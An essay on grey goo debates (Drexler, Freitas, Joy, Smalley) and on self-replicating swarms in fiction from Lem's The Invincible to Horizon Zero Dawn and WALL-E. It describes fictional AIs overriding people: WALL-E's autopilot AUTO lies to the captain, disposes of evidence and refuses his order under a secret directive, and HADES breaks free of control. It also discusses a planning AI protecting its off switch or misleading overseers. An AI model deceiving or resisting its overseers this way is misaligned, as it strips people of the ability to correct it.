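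The last row is impossible, since replicators on Earth can't outweigh the planet they are made from. The multiplication is correct, so the error must be the assumption that copying continues at the same speed however much material the replicators have used up. A kilogram of usable chemicals in Drexler's bottle would run out after about 55 doublings, or 15 hours. In another version of the example, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also quotes, the replicators sit in a chemical bath that supplies their fuel and materials. A replicator that depended on the bath would stop working if it escaped. To threaten the biosphere, it would have to run on fuel and materials it found outside.

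The copying time is also a guess. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, describes a simple system that needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to copy itself. At that rate, 36 doublings take six weeks instead of ten hours. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo suspects a basic trade-off between speed and generality. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but rely on other organisms for food, while lichens, which come closer to supporting themselves, grow slowly. Szabo also suggests that there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice. That would rule out grey goo of this kind, whereas the trade-off alone would only slow the doubling.

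### Food, fuel and heat

Freitas, a researcher at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast replicators could consume the biosphere if someone built them. He thinks such replicators are very unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design.

Living things would be the main target because they contain both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. Freitas puts the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms and takes at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited energy and perfect distribution, its descendants could use up that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

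Freitas then looks at what would slow the replicators down. Replicators that drift on the wind at ten meters a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single release. Seeding a million sites would cut this to 40 minutes, but a laboratory accident would start from only one. Replicators might also run short of particular elements. The designs he considers use much more sulfur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

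Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that replicators release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they process, so processing the whole biomass would release 5 × 10²³ joules, about a month's worth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If that heat were released within two hours, it would boil the water in the biomass.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, so replicators could work faster if they let the temperature rise. Freitas expresses this as

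*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here *t* is the time in seconds for the final doubling, *E* is the heat released in joules, and *T* is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates, and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. In this simple model, the Earth starts at 281 kelvins. After a rise of four degrees it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, and dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by that gives about 20 months. Freitas considers four degrees close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists. Faster replicators would raise the temperature further and be detected sooner.

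The 20-month estimate may be too long. Freitas estimates elsewhere that burning the biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in his calculation. If living things were their only fuel, the replicators couldn't release more heat than that, and at the same temperature they could finish in about four months. Much more efficient machines could also finish sooner, although Freitas knew of no design for one. Four months would still leave time to respond, but only if people already had the means to do so.

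The heat would not provide an early warning either. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to limit growth only when the replicators weigh 50 million tonnes, and by then only 17 doublings remain. He therefore recommends using infrared satellites to look for local hot spots long before the whole planet warms. Replicators slow enough to escape the satellites would need many years, and plant regrowth might partly replace what they consumed.

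Some of Freitas's other scenarios leave less time. In one, solar-powered "gray dust" multiplies in the air, using carbon dioxide as its raw material. If it were spread evenly from the start, it would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it three and a half hours later. Freitas proposes stopping it with defensive nanorobots that carry a fine net through the atmosphere. If 88 kilograms of them were launched from each of a million sites, they could sweep all the air on Earth in about 24 hours. He expects them to catch up because the dust would stop multiplying exponentially once it had shaded itself.

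To protect life in general, Freitas considers using around 10²¹ nanorobots to visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanks him for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities. But in a passage that Yudkowsky (2000) quotes in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney points out that Freitas's defenders can inspect every cell on the planet while his attackers are less efficient than green plants. Finney writes that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone could build such a defense.

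This is a serious problem for Freitas's conclusion that an effective defense is possible. His limits on food and heat apply to the replicators whether or not anyone is monitoring them, but his defense depends on the order in which people invent things. Freitas did propose a long-term research program on defenses and an immediate international moratorium on building, but not simulating, artificial life that forages for itself.

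### Alarm and a proposed ban

In April 2000, shortly before these exchanges, grey goo reached a much larger audience through *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) argues in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots are dangerous in a new way because they can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, "one bot can become many". Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, then lost interest when physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999, a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

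Joy worried about deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Building an atomic bomb required rare materials and protected information, but he thought knowledge alone might be enough to make a replicator. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive nanomachines. Joy replied that this system might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He preferred "relinquishment", meaning giving up certain lines of research, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by 2020, but nobody has built one.

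Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would make the world more dangerous, because it would fail to stop the research and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defenses. Joy accepted that a ban would be hard to verify, because companies were developing these technologies for sale and inspectors would need access to their secrets. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether defense could keep up with attack. If it can't, slowing the defenders does much less harm than Freitas and Merkle suppose.

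Another proposal fell between a ban and free development. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Foresight Institute and a partner organization drew up safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000. Yudkowsky, then a senior associate of the institute, summarizes two of the rules. Developers should not make replicators that can operate in a biological environment, and even replicators in vats should use a "broadcast architecture". In this design, an outside computer sends the replicator its instructions, whereas von Neumann's machine carries its own description. If the computer stops transmitting, the replicators stop copying. Grey goo has no such off switch, and real replicators would have one only if their makers chose to follow the guidelines.

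In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. By then, researchers were using the word "nanotechnology" for many things unrelated to assemblers. In 2003, the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned an independent study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. A member of its working group complained in *Physics World* that hardly a week went by without another scare story.

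The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for public debate, regulation to control exposure to nanoparticles, and immediate research into their effects on health and the environment. Nanoparticles are tiny grains of material that companies could already make, and unlike grey goo, they don't copy themselves. They were a much more ordinary problem, and regulators already had experience with harmful substances.

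### Could anyone build an assembler?

The chemist Richard Smalley thought the scare depended on a machine that could never exist. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need "magic fingers", a phrase quoted in the Foresight Institute's account of the dispute. Because these fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space around a reaction. They would also be too sticky to release the atom they were holding.

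In an open letter, which Baum reprints with three further letters, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and don't need separate handling. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, also build things without fingers.

Smalley used the comparison to argue that an assembler working like an enzyme would need water, and so couldn't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern industry. One that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that has "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler which kind of assembler he meant.

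Drexler chose a factory without water, in which conveyors bring molecules together and mechanical devices hold them in the right position to react. This should prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules never meet anything else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

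Drexler has the stronger argument about water because, as he points out, chemists already make diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from vapor. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had not found one scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to Drexler, made the broader claim that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. None of this shows that an assembler would work. Drexler answered Smalley's question about the list of reactions with theory and computer models, but only a working device could have settled it.

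Smalley's argument is also less reassuring about grey goo than he suggests. It rules out a watery replicator that makes lasers and steel, but grey goo would not have to make either. Bacteria show that a machine made of water and soft molecules can copy itself and spread. Smalley says that a water-based nanobot would have the weaknesses of a living thing. That makes it more like a new germ than Drexler's unstoppable dust, but a new germ can still do a great deal of harm.

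He also spoke out because the idea was frightening children. Before he gave a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, hundreds of them wrote essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he read the best 30. Nearly half of those children assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

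### Factories with rubber feet

Six months after this exchange, Drexler himself argued that people should stop worrying about grey goo. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explains "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Drexler and Phoenix argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't need small replicators that can live on their own. A desktop factory with tiny working parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler pictures a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

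A free-living replicator has to find and break down raw materials and carry its own computer, none of which helps it make products for customers. The factory gets its power and prepared chemicals from outside. Drexler told Smalley that such factories could still build more factories. If each made one copy a day, a single factory could become 69 billion after 36 days. But people would have to find room for every new factory, plug it in and supply it with chemicals, so they could stop the growth by not doing these things.

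Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", though he had not concluded that it was physically impossible. He said that he had sketched the worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be too excited by the benefits to think about the risks. With hindsight, he would have described desktop factories sooner and chosen a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

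Drexler had an interest in calming people down, because fear of grey goo had damaged the field he founded. Finney had complained four years earlier that the Foresight Institute seemed to have made a political decision to play the danger down. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on Drexler's motives. It is a good answer to the fear that an ordinary manufacturer might release grey goo by mistake, but it doesn't address the risk that someone might build it as a weapon. Drexler accepted this, writing that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies while competing for wealth and military advantage.

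### From replicators to thinking machines

The fear of grey goo developed alongside the fear of AI, often among the same people, rather than clearly before it. In both, a machine could consume the world without malice. Norbert Wiener published his warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose in 1960, 26 years before Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. *Engines of Creation* names "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as basic threats to life on Earth.

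Joy's essay also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. The robots would capture resources on the scale of grey goo, but by pricing people out rather than physically consuming them. Joy also quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, while condemning his crimes. Kaczynski suggests that people could come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide, as it would have been for Forster's characters in "The Machine Stops".

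Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper. He doesn't mention AI in his reply to the finished version, but one of his objections also applies to it. He doubts that military replicators would wait to be swept up in nets, and asks why they couldn't detect the defenders and hide. He compares Freitas's analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that the computer almost always rejects a wrong password, and concluding that the internet is secure. People break into computers by doing things the designers didn't expect.

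That objection is much stronger against a machine that can plan than against grey goo. Freitas could calculate how a mindless replicator would spread because it does the same thing every time. Limits on energy and heat would also apply to a planning machine, but knowing them wouldn't be enough to predict what the machine would do. Grey goo doesn't plan, so instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it, and it has no reason to protect an off switch or mislead the people looking for it.

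Drexler's solution is also harder to apply to AI. He could leave the free-living replicator out of his design because customers wanted only what it made. People who build AI to plan and act for them can't leave out those abilities without giving up the product.

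## Swarms without minds, from Lem to Horizon Zero Dawn

A cloud of identical replicators is hard to use as a villain because it has no plan for the hero to uncover and nothing to say. If K. Eric Drexler's arithmetic holds, the story could also be over in a few days. Writers and game designers must either leave the swarm mindless or turn it into a character. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem left it mindless in *The Invincible* (1964), 22 years before Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

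### How the flies won

The Invincible is a heavily armed starship that lands on the desert planet Regis III to look for its missing sister ship, the Condor. The crew find the Condor's hull pitted and its interior wrecked. Nothing lives on land. *Errare Humanum Est*, a chapter on Lem's novel, notes that the ocean is full of life, but only below 150 yards, and that the fish can sense tiny changes in the magnetic field. That sense is useful because swarms of metal "flies" control the planet. The flies are harmless singly but can gather into a black cloud and produce an electromagnetic field strong enough to erase a person's memory, leaving the victim with the mind of an infant.

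Lauda, a scientist on board, has a hypothesis about where the flies came from, which Hayles (2020) summarizes in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, a foreword to the novel. Lauda thinks a ship from another civilization landed millions of years ago and its automatic machines outlived its crew. According to *The Possibility of Community?*, an essay on the book and its adaptations, the builders had programmed these machines to survive and to maintain homeostasis, or keep their own condition steady. The machines fought the planet's animals and one another, and they could build new machines with modifications, so whatever helped a machine to last became more common. Lem calls this "necroevolution", the evolution of things that were never alive. A similar contest in Dick's "Second Variety" produces increasingly clever weapons, but the survivors on Regis III are the flies and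 some stationary machines that look like bushes.

Hayles attributes the victory of small, simple machines to their use of solar power, since a smaller machine needs less energy. A smaller machine also catches less light, but the light it catches depends on its surface, which grows with the square of its length, while its weight grows with the cube. In sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, a solid cube one meter across that weighs a tonne receives one watt per kilogram. A cube of the same material one millimeter across weighs a milligram and receives a thousandth of a watt, or 1,000 watts per kilogram. If both need the same power per kilogram, the small cube receives a thousand times as much relative to its need.

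A machine that small can't carry much of a brain, but Hayles points out that it doesn't need one. In computer simulations of shoals and flocks, each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, following rules that take a few lines of code. When a predator approaches a shoal, the closest fish turns away, its neighbors turn with it, and the whole shoal swerves without any fish deciding where the shoal should go. Lem described the same principle decades before it became familiar to scientists. But Hayles says he only minimally meets the requirement that the machines copy themselves, and the novel doesn't explain how a metal fly could find ore and turn it into another fly.

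The flies' original purpose disappeared with the civilization that built their ancestors, millions of years ago. They live on sunlight and attack whatever seems to threaten them, but they take nothing that the visitors to Regis III need. The visitors only want to find out what happened to the Condor.

### Whipping the ocean

The crew respond with increasingly powerful attacks, the strongest of them by the Cyclops, an unmanned war machine with an antimatter weapon. It fights the cloud until the cloud's field disrupts its controls, then turns back toward the ship, and the crew have to destroy it. According to *The Invincible*, a page on Lem's official website, machines, "also those created by man", are programmed to fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, and only reasoning beings can free themselves from this.

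*The Possibility of Community?* quotes the novel's argument against revenge, that punishing the cloud for what happened to the Condor would be like "whipping the ocean for having sunk a ship". Herodotus tells a similar story about the Persian king Xerxes, who had his men whip the sea after a storm destroyed his bridges. Revenge is meant to hurt someone who chose to do wrong. No fly chose to attack the Condor, and since the flies are interchangeable, destroying a million of them takes away nothing that the cloud values.

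There could still be a practical reason to destroy the flies, such as protecting the next ship, just as people fence off dangerous water without being angry at it. But the flies have become part of the planet's ecology, so destroying them would disrupt the whole planet, whereas future ships could land somewhere else.

Rohan, the ship's navigator, reaches his own conclusion while searching on foot for four missing men, who are almost certainly dead. The commander, Horpach, has left it to him to decide whether to risk another life to make sure. Hayles reads the willingness to take that risk as the clearest difference between the people and the swarm. The crew can serve together only if each of them believes that the others would come looking, which assumes that every person is irreplaceable, whereas any fly in the swarm can replace any other.

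Rohan goes alone, wearing a device that hides his brain activity, and finds some of the men dead. In a ravine, two clouds close over him, and he sees an enormous human figure, which he recognizes after a few seconds as his own reflection. Flies fall around him. He picks one up, and it warms his palm and takes off. He returns to the ship unharmed and decides to ask that people leave the planet alone, because "not everything everywhere is for us".

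His walk shows that the cloud has a kind of stop condition, since it leaves people alone when nothing nearby looks like a threat. The crew could have met that condition at any time by leaving. *The Possibility of Community?* quotes the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who argues that people win by refusing to fight, thanks to a capacity for beauty and emotion that the flies lack. The victory is odd because the flies keep the planet, though people had no use for it anyway.

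*The Possibility of Community?* also argues that the cloud is sending Rohan a message. It shows him his own image, then appears to stage a mock battle, which he takes as a warning. But the novel calls the image a reflection, which may not be deliberate, and Rohan is certain he will never understand what he has seen. According to *Errare Humanum Est*, one of Lem's main concerns was that people can't help thinking about the world in human terms, even though those terms are inadequate. Readers who see a message in the cloud's behaviour may be doing this.

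A 2023 video game by the Polish studio Starward Industries presents the swarm's display as a greeting. Its heroine, a biologist called Yasna, reaches Regis III shortly before the Invincible does. If the player lets a survivor from the Condor launch a nuclear strike, the flies multiply and take over the planet. In one of the peaceful endings, Yasna releases some flies she has collected, and the swarm forms her face against the sky. This gives players a hopeful reason not to attack, but it weakens Lem's comparison with the sea, because a swarm that can thank Yasna for her kindness may also be responsible for what it did to the Condor.

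### Replicators that can talk

The replicators in Greg Bear's "Blood Music" have minds almost from the beginning. The story appeared in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983, and Bear expanded it into a novel two years later. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a biotechnology company, turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers. His employer orders him to destroy them, but he injects them into his body and walks out of the building. The company has noticed the danger and given the right order, but the order fails because Ulam wants to save his experiment.

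The cells, which he calls noocytes, multiply and become intelligent. They correct his eyesight and strengthen his body, then remake it for purposes of their own. They spread to other people, whose bodies dissolve into sheets of living material that eventually cover North America. This disaster consumes more people than any in Lem's fiction. But Campbell (2002), reviewing the novel, says it only looks like an ordinary horror story at first. The noocytes absorb people into a shared consciousness without destroying them, aren't hostile, and respect the wishes of anyone who doesn't want to be transformed.

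That respect comes too late for many people. Ulam's first contacts catch the noocytes without knowing it and are never asked. People can refuse later only because the noocytes have learned that there are other minds to consult. It's also unclear what has happened to the people who agreed or never had the chance to refuse. Campbell writes that individual identity is lost in the living sheets. Readers who think a person can survive this may regard the ending as a kind of heaven, while others will conclude that a continent's people have died and been replaced.

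Bear's swarm is intelligent, so his characters can talk with it, which Lem ruled out with his. Campbell complains that there is too little of this, and would gladly have traded some of Ulam for more talk between the noocytes and a doctor about how they understand the human body, which to them is a small universe. The noocytes are also so capable that they face few obstacles. When the Russians launch nuclear weapons at them, they prevent the bombs from exploding, and in the end they leave ordinary matter behind. Robert Freitas's limits on food and heat don't constrain replicators that can do this. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer of *Blood Music* prefers the original story and finds the novel's explanations vague and unsatisfying.

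Wil McCarthy's *Bloom* (1998) is closer to grey goo as Drexler described it, at least for most of the book. Shalizi's 1998 review, *The Mildew That Ate New Guinea*, describes the premise. Around 2086, self-replicating machines called mycora escaped in the highlands of New Guinea and converted the Earth's living matter, including most of humanity, into more of themselves. They then became able to digest almost every inorganic material too. Sunlight and the solar wind carried their spores to everything inside the orbit of Mars. By 2106, at most a few million people are left, in the asteroids and on moons of Jupiter and Saturn.

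Distance from the Sun helps protect the settlements around Jupiter. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its moons receive about one twenty-seventh as much sunlight per unit area, and the mycora don't do well in the cold. The settlements also have artificial immune systems, like the one Drexler proposed for the biosphere. The plot begins when the mycora seem to be absorbing the machinery of these defenses and may be about to adapt to the cold as well.

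The authorities send a ship into the infested region. Its coating is supposed to make the mycora take it for part of the swarm and leave it alone, but nobody could test this without surrounding it with mycora. The crew have orders to drop detectors on Mars, the Moon and the Earth, and discover on the way that the detectors can also serve as bombs. They work out that setting one off in the Sun could destroy most of the mycora in the inner solar system but, like Lem's crew, decide against it.

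Then the mycora break through the hull and form a humanlike spokesperson. It explains that the swarm is intelligent and means no harm, and that most of the people it consumed are still alive inside it in some form. For twenty years people have had no way to tell the swarm to stop, but the spokesperson tells the crew how to mark places that the mycora will stay out of.

McCarthy prepares for this with an analogy to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that travel across the grid, patterns that create other patterns, and even patterns that can carry out any calculation a computer can. A mind could in principle arise in the same way from mycora that individually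 understand nothing. But the analogy doesn't show that such a mind is likely, or give any reason why it should be friendly.

Shalizi enjoys the book but calls its ending "both formulaic and not very sensible". He also expects that if anyone ever makes grey goo, the novel will almost certainly prove "wildly optimistic". He has a point even without the ending, since McCarthy leaves a few million survivors and a boundary that holds for two decades. The ending then brings back most of the dead. This rescues the characters from a war they couldn't win, but it removes much of the horror from the opening scenes, in which mycora consume people from the feet up.

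### A camera that learns to hunt

In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), a company called Xymos builds a swarm of self-replicating microscopic particles to fulfill a contract with the American military for a flying camera. The particles can't hold together in a strong wind, so the company releases them in the Nevada desert, hoping they will evolve a solution. To keep the swarm working toward a goal, the programmers have used code modeled on how predators pursue prey. Pursuit is a reasonable proxy for keeping a target in view, but as the swarm gets better at it, it begins to kill animals and then people.

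The early swarm in Crichton's *Prey* is mindless and has no malice, and the narrator, a programmer who knows its code, survives by working out what its rules will make it do. Later swarms learn to imitate human faces and live inside human bodies, including that of the narrator's wife. This gives the book a more personal enemy and the suspicion found in "Second Variety", where anyone may be a machine. But once the swarm can scheme, the narrator can no longer predict its behavior from its code, and the book becomes a story about possession.

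The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the novel for *The New York Review of Books* in 2003, objected that the chase is physically impossible. The smaller something is, the more the air's viscosity slows it down, so air is more like syrup to tiny creatures. As a rule, top speed falls in proportion to length. Dyson estimated that a flying nanorobot could reach, at a generous upper limit, about a tenth of an inch per second. At that speed, a swarm would need about eleven hours to cross a hundred meters of desert, and anyone it chased could walk away. To fly like a swarm of insects, the robots would have to be about as big as insects, which is roughly the size of Lem's flies.

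The objection rules out a swarm that hunts, but not replicators in general. The wind could still carry them, as it does in Freitas's calculations. A drifting cloud of replicators would be dangerous to a continent, but it could not chase anyone through a laboratory, and Crichton needed a swarm that could pick out one man and follow him.

Crichton's swarm also evolves at a pace that is hard to believe. It goes from faulty camera to convincing impostor within weeks, while Lem's machines take millions of years to become flies. Rapid copying would speed up evolution, but selection can act only on variations that have already appeared, and a face good enough to fool a colleague would need a great many of them.

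### War machines without a back door

The video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, which the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games released in 2017, is set in the 31st century, long after its swarm has finished. People live in tribes among animal-shaped machines, and a young hunter called Aloy gradually learns what happened to the civilization before hers. In the 2060s, Faro Automated Solutions had sold armies of robots that could build more of themselves and use living matter as fuel when they had no other supply. The company encrypted their control systems so heavily that no enemy could take them over, but left itself no back door. When one of these armies stopped obeying its owner, no one could order it to stop. It kept fighting, copying itself and consuming living matter until the Earth had no life left.

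Each of these features would appeal to a general. An army that eats what it finds doesn't depend on supply lines, and one that builds its own replacements doesn't have to wait for reinforcements. Leaving out a back door removes a weakness that an enemy might discover. The company's head, Ted Faro, didn't intend to end the world, and humanity might have survived any one of these features without the others.

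Drexler's later reassurance about grey goo relies on factories that stay plugged in. That suits manufacturers, but an army can't depend on such a factory. The Foresight Institute's broadcast architecture, in which machines need a constant signal from outside, would have saved Faro's world. But it would be hard to persuade soldiers to accept it, because an enemy could stop the whole army by jamming the signal.

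The robots are the size of vehicles and buildings, so Dyson's limit on speed doesn't apply to them. In the game, they need a little over a year to strip the planet, which isn't far from the 20 months in one of Freitas's examples for microscopic replicators. The engineer Elisabet Sobeck calculates that a computer could break the robots' encryption and find the code to shut them down, but that this would take decades, and everyone will be dead by then. Her team therefore builds an artificial intelligence, GAIA, to keep searching for the code, shut the robots down, and restore life using stored genetic material and new machines.

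The swarm never becomes a character. It doesn't speak or bargain, and by Aloy's time most of it is rusting in the ground. The game's characters include Faro, whom players can blame in a way that would make no sense with the robots. Most of the machines Aloy fights descend from GAIA's caretakers for the new biosphere rather than from Faro's swarm, and they became dangerous after people began hunting them for parts.

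The game also has a villain that can talk: HADES, one of GAIA's subordinate programs. Sobeck's team built HADES to wipe out any failed attempt at restoring the biosphere so that GAIA could start again. Centuries later, HADES breaks free of GAIA and tries to wipe out a thriving biosphere by waking Faro's robots. Aloy can stop it because Sobeck's team, unlike Faro, built an override.

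## The autopilot that obeys an old order: WALL-E

Ted Faro's company, in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, left itself no way to stop its robots. In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, the builders of the starliner Axiom included a manual override, but nobody has used it in the nearly 700 years that the autopilot, AUTO, has been in charge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *WALL-E* entry describes the film as a love story between two robots, told through mime and aimed at children. The film also has two machines that outlive their purpose. The title robot compacts rubbish on an Earth that people have left, and AUTO has a secret order never to take the Axiom's passengers home.

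### The last cleaner

By the early 22nd century, a corporation called Buy n Large runs almost everything, and rubbish covers the Earth. The company sends people into space on what it advertises as a five-year cruise and leaves thousands of small robots to clean up. By 2805, only one of them, WALL-E, still works. He scoops rubbish into his chest, presses it into cubes and stacks them into towers as tall as skyscrapers. He runs on sunlight and takes spare parts from broken robots.

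Stanton traces the idea to a lunch with other Pixar writers in 1994, when he asked what would happen if humanity left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last robot. The film doesn't specify when WALL-E should stop, but presumably it is when the planet is clean, which he could never achieve alone. If he made 600 cubes a day, each a quarter of a cubic meter, and the rubbish lay one meter deep over all the land on Earth, he would need about 2.7 billion years to compact it all.

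The company gave up on the cleanup in 2110, so the purpose of WALL-E's task has lapsed. His work does no harm, since nobody lives on Earth and he takes nothing that people need. It even turns out to be useful, because he finds a living seedling when he cuts open an old refrigerator. If he had recognized in 2110 that his work was pointless and switched himself off, he would not have found the plant. The people he works for are still alive, unlike the family in Bradbury's story, so his work can regain its purpose.

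WALL-E isn't strict about his duties either. He stops at sunset, takes home objects he likes, and abandons the job to follow EVE, a probe looking for plants. Unlike AUTO, he also develops a need to communicate. In Quint's 2007 interview, *Quint sits down with WALL-E director Andrew Stanton!!!*, Stanton says he wanted a machine that was "just doing what it was built for" and then developed this need.

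### Two messages from the chief executive

Shelby Forthright, the head of Buy n Large, left the Axiom two sets of instructions. The first is a recording for the captain. The ship sends probes to Earth every year, and if one brings back a living plant, the captain is to place it in a machine called the holo-detector, after which the ship will fly home automatically. The plant serves as evidence that Earth is habitable, so finding one is the condition for ending the cruise.

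The second message, directive A113, reached the ship in 2110, when the five-year cruise was due to end. Forthright addressed it to the autopilots. *WALL-E Duty Quotes*, on the study-guide site Shmoop, quotes part of the message, in which Forthright says that the cleanup has failed, that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable, and that he is cancelling the return. He adds that staying in space will be easier than trying to fix the problem. According to *Directive A-113*, on the fan-written Pixar Wiki, the order went to every starliner and told the autopilots to take full control.

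Forthright may have been right about conditions in 2110, but he gave the order no expiry date and didn't tell the autopilots what evidence would justify ending it. Suppose toxicity was 100 times the safe level that year and halved every 50 years. Earth would have become safe after about 330 years, in the 2440s. The same order would have protected people until then and kept them away from a habitable planet for the next 360 years.

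The film doesn't explain why the order was secret. Buy n Large had promised its passengers a short trip, so it had an obvious reason to hide from them that they could never go home. Secrecy may also have been a company habit, since EVE tells WALL-E that her directive is classified, though it is only to find plants. Because of the secrecy, no captain could ask whether the order still made sense. In an earlier version of the film, AUTO watched old videos of the cleanup failing. Stanton cut the scene to keep the audience wondering why anyone would take the plant.

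Shmoop asks why the ship keeps sending probes if A113 forbids a return. Perhaps nobody stopped the search when Forthright cancelled the return. Both instructions could stay in force for centuries because every probe came back without a plant. Nobody disconnected the holo-detector either, so a plant could still send the ship home, and AUTO has to keep the one EVE brings out of the machine.

### Why the captain cannot overrule it

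AUTO reports EVE's discovery to the captain, as the routine requires. But when the captain opens the compartment in her chest, the plant is gone, and AUTO tells him that EVE's memory is faulty. In fact, AUTO has ordered its assistant, a small robot called GO-4, to get rid of the plant. WALL-E and EVE recover it, and the captain decides to go home.

The captain orders AUTO to explain its objection, and AUTO plays him the message. He replies that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant is living proof that Forthright was wrong. AUTO answers, "Irrelevant, Captain," in the dialogue quoted on IMDb's *WALL·E (2008)* page.

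AUTO is correct by the wording of the order. The plant undermines Forthright's reason for the order, but he did not make the order depend on that reason. Suppose an official tells a guard to keep a road closed because the bridge ahead has collapsed. Once the bridge is rebuilt, a sensible guard opens the road, or at least asks whether to. A guard who follows only the order's wording will keep turning drivers away indefinitely.

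AUTO obeys the captain in matters other than directive A113, and even reveals a classified message when he insists. It seems to rank A113 above the captain's orders, and his orders above the secrecy of A113. Only someone with more authority than the captain could withdraw the directive, and everyone who had that authority died centuries ago. In "Autofac", O'Neill can't find a signal that the factories will interpret as a command, whereas AUTO understands the captain's orders but he lacks the rank to override A113.

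Governments usually avoid this problem by giving authority to an office, so that a new president can revoke a dead president's orders, but Forthright has no successor. An expiry date would also have helped, but only if he had chosen carefully what would happen next. A directive that lapsed after five years and sent the ship home automatically might have delivered the passengers to a poisoned planet in 2115. Returning the decision to the captain, along with the latest probe results, would have been safer, and Forthright's first message had come close to doing that.

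*Human crisis*, a student essay on an Emory University site, argues that AUTO misinterpreted an ambiguous directive, which it quotes as forbidding a return unless life is "proven sustainable". But neither AUTO's summary of its orders nor the part of the message that Shmoop quotes contains that exception, and the captain doesn't appeal to one when he holds up the plant. The order seems dangerous because it is so clear. The essay argues more convincingly that a company chief decided for all of humanity without any public or legal check, then kept the decision from the people it affected.

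### Is AUTO a villain?

AUTO is a ship's wheel with a single eye, and it hangs from the ceiling like a spider. Stanton intended it as a homage to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he names as an influence in Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall?E'* (2008). He gave AUTO a synthetic voice because he wanted it to be "cold, zeros & ones, calculating, and soulless". The two machines also have similar orders. HAL knows the real purpose of its mission, which the authorities have kept from the astronauts who are awake.

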